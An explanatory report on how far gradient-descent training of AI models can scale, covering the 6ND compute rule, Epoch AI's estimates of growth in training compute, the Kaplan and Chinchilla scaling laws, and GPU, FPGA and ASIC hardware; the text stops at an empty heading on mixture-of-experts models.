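# How far gradient-descent training can scale: compute, data, and the outlook for GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs

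## What gradient-descent training is and how its cost is counted

Developers train almost every leading AI system with gradient descent. A computer measures how wrong a model's outputs are on a batch of examples, works out which direction to change each of the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, changes them all slightly, and repeats. For more than a decade, developers have improved their systems largely by training bigger models on more data, which takes more computation each time. *AI scaling*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that this has consistently improved performance.

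How far gradient-descent training can scale depends on the answers to three questions. Do further gains require more computing and more data, or can better methods substitute for them? How much of the computing can specialised chips supply? Will chip production, electricity, money, a shortage of data or something else stop the growth? Answering any of these requires a measure of computing that does not depend on the machine or the year, usually the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

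### Parameters, tokens and loss

A neural network is a long formula, arranged in layers, that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function to the results (setting negative values to zero, for example) and passes them on. The weights are the network's parameters, and they start out random. N is the number of parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has about 175 billion.

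Language models process text as tokens, each of which is typically a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 20.3 million web documents containing 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. D stands for the number of tokens a model trains on.

Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures how poor the prediction was, and equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives zero. Training reduces the average loss over many tokens. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

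### One step of gradient descent

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the standard update rule, which in simplified notation is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

where θₜ is the whole set of parameters at step t, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. The minus sign makes the step go downhill. The method is "stochastic" because the computer estimates the gradient from a sample of the data, a mini-batch, instead of going through the entire dataset before every small adjustment.

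A model with one parameter shows the whole cycle. The model predicts y as w × x, and its only training example is x = 2, y = 6, so the right value of w is 3. Training starts with w = 1 and uses the squared error as the loss.

- Forward pass: the prediction is 1 × 2 = 2.
- Error: the prediction is 4 too low, so the loss is 16.
- Backward pass: the slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The loss falls as w rises.
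- Update: with a learning rate of 0.05, w becomes 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.

The new prediction is 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3. If the learning rate were 0.3 instead, the first step would overshoot to w = 5.8 and raise the loss to about 31.

In a real network the slopes are harder to compute, because a change to an early layer alters everything after it. Backpropagation, the algorithm that performs the backward pass, computes every slope in one sweep from the output back to the input. Changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the model would instead take about 175 billion runs per step for GPT-3. Suppose the prediction is w₂ × h, where h is w₁ × x. The computer starts with g, the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. It multiplies g by h to get the slope for w₂. It also multiplies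 g by w₂ to get the slope for h, then multiplies that by x to get the slope for w₁. So w₂ requires one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for its own slope and one for the slope passed to the previous layer. This is why the backward pass is counted as about twice the computation of the forward pass.

Lavie and colleagues report that gradient descent mostly avoids getting stuck at poor solutions when training deep networks, although the loss has many dips and flat regions and classical theory would predict a bad result. The common belief is that poor local minima are rare when there are very many parameters. The usual obstacle is thought to be a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls away in some direction, and the randomness of the mini-batches helps the optimiser escape it. They also note that a complete explanation is still missing. Almost all modern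 optimisers are variants of gradient descent. Kaplan and colleagues, for instance, mostly used Adam, and their standard run took 250,000 steps with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens in each, or about 131 billion tokens, counting repeats.

### Why the work suits parallel chips

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which form a square table, or matrix. Running a batch of tokens through the layer means multiplying a matrix of token values by the matrix of weights. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, a 2025 online textbook by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls a deep-learning model "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". The backward pass also consists of matrix multiplications.

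Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum that doesn't depend on the others, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic circuits can compute thousands of entries at once. *AI Chips*, a 2020 analysis by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes the advantage of AI chips over central processing units (CPUs) largely to their ability to run these identical, predictable and independent calculations in parallel, while a CPU runs them largely in sequence.

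Memory is the other half of the explanation. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 9.89×10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can fetch only about 3.35×10^12 bytes a second from its main memory. It therefore needs to perform roughly 300 operations per byte fetched to stay busy. Multiplying two lists of numbers together and adding up the results takes only about half an operation per byte, so the chip would sit idle nearly all the time. A matrix multiplication performs far more operations per byte because each weight is fetched once and used for every token in the batch. How To Scale Your Model calculates that the number of operations per byte roughly equals the number of tokens in the batch, as long as the batch is small compared with the matrix. A few hundred tokens per copy of the model are therefore enough to keep the chip busy, and training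 batches are much larger.

The advantage grows with matrix size, because doubling every dimension of the two matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data to move by only four. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives this as a large part of why developers favour designs dominated by matrix multiplication. The scaling applies to traffic between a chip and its own memory; links between chips have their own limits.

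### Six operations per parameter per token

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one input, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. That makes two FLOP per parameter for each token. The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size, one for the slopes of the parameters and one for the signal to the previous layer, and so costs four. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, sets out the count for a single layer with n parameters as 2n + 2n + 2n = 6n. Over N parameters and D tokens, training compute is

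C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues used the rule in early 2020, in the form of 6N operations per training token. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, applied it to GPT-3, with 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.746×10^11) × (3×10^11) ≈ 3.14×10^23 FLOP

FLOP counts the operations in a training run, while FLOP/s measures how fast hardware performs them. Training GPT-3 took 3.14×10^23 FLOP. One H100 at its 16-bit peak would need about ten years to do that work, and a thousand would need less than four days if they lost nothing in coordination. *OCCAM* (2026), which estimates training costs for models of living cells, likewise notes that extra GPUs can change the training time without changing the operation count. Training runs reached 5×10^26 FLOP in 2025, about 1,600 times GPT-3's total.

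The rule is an approximation that leaves out part of the attention mechanism. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, this mechanism compares each token with the others in the same passage. The comparisons involve no parameters, and the computation they require grows with the square of the passage's length. Brown and colleagues ignored them because they typically make up less than 10% of the total. For GPT-3, with passages of 2,048 tokens and layers 12,288 numbers wide, the formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) implies that they take at most about 3% as much computation as the other matrix products. The omission becomes serious when models are trained on very long passages. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that the comparisons take more computation than everything else once a passage exceeds eight times the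 layer width, or about 64,000 tokens for a model with layers about 8,000 numbers wide.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N should count only the parameters that each token uses, which may be a small fraction of the advertised total. Each layer of such a model has many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, typically two. Brown and colleagues made a similar correction for T5, an older Google model in which each token passes through half of the parameters, by counting three FLOP per parameter per token instead of six.

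Chips may also do more arithmetic than 6ND. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory. They occupy 84 terabytes in How To Scale Your Model's example of a 64-layer model with four million tokens in a batch. To save memory, developers often discard many of these results and compute them again when needed. The Megatron-LM system repeated the entire forward pass, which raised the count from 6ND to 8ND. Estimates of C normally exclude this extra arithmetic because it doesn't add to what the model learns.

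### Reinforcement learning and use after training

The training described so far is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict existing text, and 6ND estimates its compute well. Developers then adjust the model further, increasingly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own outputs and learns from rewards for them.

*CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on an open model for computer code, describes a reinforcement learning (RL) procedure in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and each attempt earns a reward. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then changes the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. A cap limits how much any one update can exploit the difference. If every attempt earns the same reward, the differences are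 all zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts. This is still gradient descent, but the model has to generate the data, at two FLOP per parameter per token, before it trains on that data at six, so each generated token takes at least eight FLOP per parameter. Some methods also run a reward model, which scores the outputs, and a critic, which predicts the reward at every token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts additional compute per token for each of these networks. A 6ND estimate from the pretraining data alone will therefore be too low for a model with a long RL stage.

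Inference is the use of the model after training. It needs only the forward pass, which takes two FLOP per parameter per token, and it doesn't change the parameters. This is true even when GPT-3 performs a new task from examples in its prompt, as Brown and colleagues showed it could. GPT-3 uses about 3.5×10^11 FLOP per token, a tiny fraction of its training compute, but the total grows with use. After 900 billion tokens, three times the training data, inference has used as much compute as training did.

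### The chips and a common unit for them

Three kinds of chip come up in discussions of AI hardware.

- A **GPU** (graphics processing unit) is a programmable chip that performs many calculations in parallel. Designers originally made it for graphics; Nvidia's H100 is the reference model for AI.
- An **FPGA** (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. ACM Queue describes it as a set of configurable logic blocks with programmable connections between them.
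- An **ASIC** (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip that engineers design for one kind of work, with its circuits fixed at the factory. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium are the main examples in AI training.

Sources differ on which chips count as ASICs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) follows common usage and classes the TPU and Trainium as ASICs, while the *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) puts the TPU in a separate category for chips that operate on whole arrays of numbers.

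Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The 16-bit specifications give the same ratio. These ratios compare specified peak speeds, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. A company's H100e total is also larger than its training capacity, because the same chips have to run research experiments and inference.

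## Measuring how fast training runs have grown

Few developers now publish the training compute of their largest models, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the institute's database of AI models, describes two main methods. One counts operations with the 6ND rule. The other works from the hardware:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

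Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or one another, so large runs typically reach 30–50%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows N and D, because a hardware estimate usually requires guessing the utilisation.

### One run, estimated both ways

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, to apply both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Every token passes through all the parameters, so the count is

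6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

which matches the total that Meta reports.

For the hardware method, the model card on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. Meta used at most 16,384 GPUs at once, so the work took at least 78 days. It measured utilisation of 38–43%, depending on the stage of training, and 41% in the main configuration with 16,384 GPUs. With the H100's 16-bit peak speed, that gives

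(3.084×10^7 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89×10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5×10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate is 19% higher than the count. About half of the difference probably comes from the attention comparisons that 6ND leaves out. Nvidia puts the arithmetic for training this model on an 8,192-token passage at 2.17×10^16 FLOP, which is 9% more than 6N per token. The rest may be chip time that contributed nothing to pretraining. Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory, and the GPU-hour total may also include later training stages.

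A gap of 19% is small for estimates of training compute. Epoch AI gives each record in its database a 90% interval, which spans a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported a week of training on one GPU but not the number format, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of four. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

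When even such reports are missing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's score. A developer with better data or methods will get the same score from less compute, so this approach can overestimate. It also assumes the link between compute and performance, and Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of that link.

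### The record since 1952

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected training compute estimates for 123 milestone systems and fitted exponential trends to them. Training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, until 2010, and much faster after that. In late 2015, a separate group of very large models appeared, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, that used 100 to 1,000 times as much training compute as the rest.

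| Trend | Models | Doubling time (interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× |
| Deep learning, regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× |

The fitted growth rate depends heavily on which models the analyst includes. Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale models by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. With so few models, the slower growth in the last row could be noise. Earlier analyses of smaller samples gave very different answers. OpenAI's "AI and Compute" found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012–2018, while Alex Lyzhov found one of more than two years for 2018–2020, after noticing that GPT-3 took only 1.5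 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo.

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with three times as many estimates and a simpler rule, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when released. Frontier compute grew 5.3× a year between 2010 and May 2024, but growth slowed around 2018 to 4.2× a year (90% interval 3.6–4.9×). The 4.2× figure excludes two versions of AlphaGo, which spent most of their compute on simulating games. Including them lowers it to 3.3×. Language models started far behind the frontier, but their training compute grew faster until they caught up around mid-2020. After that, compute for the largest language models grew 5.0× a year, with a wide interval of 3.1–7.3×.

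Epoch AI also extrapolated from GPT-3 at 4–5× a year and got 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2×10^25 FLOP. This match is not an independent test of the growth rate, because Epoch AI derived that rate partly from models released after GPT-3. Data from before GPT-3 would have supported growth rates from 3.2× to 6.9× a year, which predict about 0.8×10^25 to 7×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

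In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown roughly 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4–6×. Over five years, 4× a year multiplies compute by about 1,000 and 6× by about 7,800. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the same trend as a doubling every 5.2 months, or a roughly 10,000-fold rise among the five largest models since 2020. Compute rose 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in May 2020 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. That is 4.2× a year, somewhat below the trend, probably because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time.

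The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also puts growth in training compute at about 5× a year, but it takes its chart from Epoch AI, so it is not an independent check. Most of the public evidence on this trend comes from one database.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run can grow because it uses more chips, lasts longer or uses faster chips. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these factors for frontier models since 2018. The shares in the last column follow from the logarithms of the three growth rates.

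| Source of growth | Growth per year (10th–90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI finds when it fits training compute directly. They differ because many models lack one or two of the three figures. For models with all three, the product grows 4.3× a year. Utilisation may also have added a little growth. It rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch AI considers that sample too small to include.

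Faster chips therefore account for only about a quarter of the growth. Developers achieved the rest by using more chips and running them for longer. If we count only the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the share due to the number of chips rises to nearly half.

### Why runs longer than about nine months stop paying

A developer that starts a run commits to the chips and training methods of that day. Starting later means fewer months of training, but with better chips and methods. Beyond a certain run length, the extra months are worth less than the improvements the developer would get by waiting.

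Suppose the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of t years has to begin t years before that date. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

t × e^(−gt)

The first factor rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier, on older technology. Their product peaks at t = 1/g.

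Epoch AI estimates that better methods triple the value of a given amount of compute each year and that computing speed per dollar grows 1.35× a year. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/g ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, the same figure Epoch AI reports. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that uncertainty comes from the rate of progress in methods, which could be anywhere from 2× to 6× a year. The best length would be 12 months at 2× and less than six months at 6×.

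The limit is soft. In this formula, six-month and 12-month runs are each about 6% worse than the best one, and an 18-month run is 30% worse. Developers could therefore run for a year with little loss, but they would gain very little from going beyond six months.

Epoch AI looked at 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew 1.4× a year (1.3–1.5×). On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month mark in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If other trends continued, growth in training compute would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster. The calculation leaves out growth in budgets because Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress. If they could also adopt better methods mid-run, longer runs would make more sense than the formula implies.

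### The gap in the record since 2025

GPT-5 was probably the first model in the GPT series to need less training compute than its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stages after pretraining, and applied it to a smaller model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the AI publication Transformer, notes that earlier GPT models had grown by about two orders of magnitude each time. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI was disappointed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

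GPT-4.5's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With 16-bit arithmetic and 30–50% utilisation, the hardware method gives roughly 0.9×10^26 to 7×10^26 FLOP. The true figure is probably nearer the middle, because the ends of this range assume that every input is at its lowest or every input is at its highest.

One company's smaller flagship doesn't show that the industry's largest runs have stopped growing. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed at about 5×10^26. In September 2026, more than a year later, Grok 4 was still the largest run with a published estimate. If runs had grown 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest would have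 reached about 3×10^27 FLOP by then.

No public estimate exists for the leading closed models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether such a run took place. It is equally hard to check Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would probably not follow GPT-5 in using less compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Epoch AI can add a model to its database only once the public knows about it, some time after training, and can estimate the compute only if enough details come out. It expects that the largest models will generally become publicly known, so the missing information is mostly about how developers trained them.

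The figure of 5× a year is therefore well supported up to mid-2025 and untested after that. Estimates became scarce at that point, so the lack of a larger one is not evidence that growth stopped. The fitted line still slopes upwards, but it rests mostly on earlier models and is not a good reason to assume that growth continued. Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP is best read as a minimum for the largest run so far, subject to the error in that estimate.

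Hardware for a much larger run exists. Trends in AI puts the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If they all trained one model at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the total used to train Grok 4. Whether a developer would do this depends on what else it needs the chips for.

### How developers divide their compute

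The best breakdown of compute spending covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, $2 billion on compute for research and $1.8 billion on inference. It based these estimates on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. For the research figure, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI spread the cost over two years in its accounts. All the figures include projections for the last quarter and presumably exclude what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

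The $3 billion for "training" covers much more than the runs that produced released models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI combines the two into $5 billion for research and development and estimates the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and hourly price implies a cost of about $0.4 billion, or 8% of the $5 billion. The top of every range gives only about $1.2 billion. After adding the other released models, Epoch AI finds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, including trial runs that test a design before the developer commits to it at full scale.

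Inference took a larger share the following year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. OpenAI's total compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. It more than quadrupled in the year OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

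A single run is small compared with a fleet of that size. At 40% utilisation, 1.74 million H100-equivalents perform about 2.2×10^28 FLOP in a year, so a run as large as Grok 4 would occupy all of them for about eight days. The fleet can double while the largest run stays the same if the new chips are used to serve more users, run more experiments or train more models of moderate size. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep models small, because a model with half as many active parameters takes about half as much compute to serve, and the saving grows with the number of users.

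A developer with a relatively small fleet can also have a very large training run. Of the five developers that Epoch AI compared at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, had the least compute, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. Yet the largest run with a public estimate is xAI's. A developer can make its largest run grow faster than its fleet by giving that run a bigger share of the chips, which leaves fewer for experiments and customers.

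## Predicting the gain from a larger model and more data

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of data beforehand. To do this, it fits a formula called a scaling law to small training runs and uses it to predict the result of a large one.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, divide the work of making a prediction into four stages. The developer decides how to build and train models of each size, trains a series of small ones, measures each model's loss on text kept out of training, and fits a curve to the results. Extending the curve gives a predicted loss for models nobody has trained yet.

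The curve is usually a power law. If y equals k/x^p, multiplying x by ten divides y by 10^p, whatever the starting value. On a graph with logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, which is easy to extend. The small runs can show that the line is straight over the range they cover, but not that it stays straight beyond that range.

### Kaplan's law and the Chinchilla law

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained language models on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding embeddings, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. Loss fell in proportion to N^−0.076 when only the number of parameters (N) limited it, to D^−0.095 when only the number of training tokens (D) did, and to C^−0.050 when they allocated the compute (C) optimally. According to these power laws, doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 5%, and using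 ten times the compute would lower it by 11%.

The best division of compute (C) strongly favoured large models, with model size (N) growing as C^0.73 and training data (D) as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much data. Several developers built large models trained on relatively little data. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on about half a token.

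Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a very different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and training data.

- **Training curves.** They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
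- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. For each budget they fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best size.
- **A formula for the loss.** They fitted one equation in N and D to the final losses of all the runs.

The three methods gave exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when compute increases tenfold.

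Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its data, but it comes from a single pair of models, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that they had no tests at intermediate scales.

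### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues because of the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended before the learning rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They copied the main features of Kaplan's set-up for models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one feature after another on two datasets.

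| Set-up | Exponent of C for the best N |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.84–0.86 |
| Compute of the output layer included | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.50–0.52 |

The first row corresponds to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before adjusting for batch size. The adjustment lowered their figure to 0.73.

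The output layer turns the model's final list of numbers into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out understates the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the test and by 90% for the smallest. Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models had to train for longer than they should have to get past it. Lowering the learning rate made little difference, and the final set-up matched Chinchilla's result without it.

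These flaws mostly affected small models, but they changed the recommended size of large ones. If compute rises 100,000-fold, an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.50 makes the recommended model 14 times as large.

### The best split of a fixed budget

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because even a perfect model cannot predict the next word with certainty. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. Their sum is the reducible loss.

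A fixed budget ties N to D. Since C = 6ND, a model with N parameters can train on C/(6N) tokens. A larger model shrinks the second term but leaves fewer tokens and so raises the third. The loss is lowest where a small change in N lowers one term by exactly as much as it raises the other. Setting the derivative of L with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with D = C/(6N) gives the best size and amount of data:

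N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α equals β, both exponents are one half, and N and D grow at the same rate. Substituting these values back into the formula shows that both terms of the reducible loss shrink together:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The published constants were wrong. The Epoch AI study *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the runs, which were recovered from the positions and colours of the points in one of Hoffmann's graphs.

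| | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the optimiser stop before it reached the best constants. A lead author of the Hoffmann paper confirmed this. The same fault produced an implausibly narrow interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of N, a precision that would have needed about 600,000 runs. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

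The refit is the better guide because it agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla. However, it relies on data read from a graph, and Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more.

### What ten times the compute buys

With the original constants, αβ/(α+β) is 0.155, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.155, or 0.70, a 30% reduction. With the refit constants, the exponent is 0.178 and the reduction is 34%. The next table applies both sets of constants to a budget of 5×10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of the Grok 4 run, and to a budget ten times larger.

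| | Original constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Best parameters at 5×10^26 FLOP | 0.88 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| Best tokens at 5×10^26 FLOP | 94 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Reducible loss at 5×10^26 FLOP | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| Reducible loss at 5×10^27 FLOP | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Total loss at 5×10^26 FLOP | 1.772 | 1.864 |
| Total loss at 5×10^27 FLOP | 1.749 | 1.848 |

Returns diminish because each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. In the refit, the gain is 0.016 for the first tenfold increase and about 0.011 for the next, which takes ten times as much compute. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute with the refit and 88 times with the original constants. If compute grew 5× a year, either increase would take between two and three years.

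The total loss also falls much more slowly than the reducible part, by about 1% in this example. Kaplan's law predicts an 11% drop for the same increase because it has no E and so treats all of the loss as reducible. Kaplan and colleagues expected their curve to flatten eventually, but saw no sign of this in their runs.

The example illustrates the formula and is not a forecast for any real system. A budget of 5×10^26 FLOP is more than 100,000 times the largest of Hoffmann's fixed budgets. The refit's standard error for E is 0.03, about twice the gain that the formula predicts from ten times the compute, so these runs are not enough to determine how close a model of this size is to the floor. The formula also applies only when every token is new, so developers who repeat data need a different one.

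### Why developers train small models past the optimum

The best split between model size and data minimises the loss for a given training budget, but does not account for smaller models being cheaper to serve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained.

The refit gives a rough estimate of the extra compute needed to train a smaller model to the same loss. Suppose a developer halves N from its best value. The size term rises by 27%, so the data term has to fall by 29% to compensate, which takes 2.5 times as many tokens. Training then takes 26% more compute, but the finished model uses half as much compute per token. At six FLOP per parameter per token for training and two for inference, the savings offset the extra training compute once the model has processed about 1.6 times as many tokens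 as the larger model would have trained on. A widely used model can easily pass that point, and the smaller model also needs less compute to generate outputs during RL.

The data and compute needed to reach the same loss rise quickly as the model shrinks. A model a quarter of the best size needs 18 times the tokens and 4.5 times the compute. Below about 15% of the best size, no amount of data is enough, because the loss term for model size alone exceeds the larger model's whole reducible loss.

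*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually plan to overtrain small and medium production models but often still train the largest model in a family near the optimum. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, fits this description. The Chinchilla split is therefore most useful for the very large runs that drive the trend in training compute, and is a poor guide to the size of the models most people use.

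### Counting parameters in mixture-of-experts models

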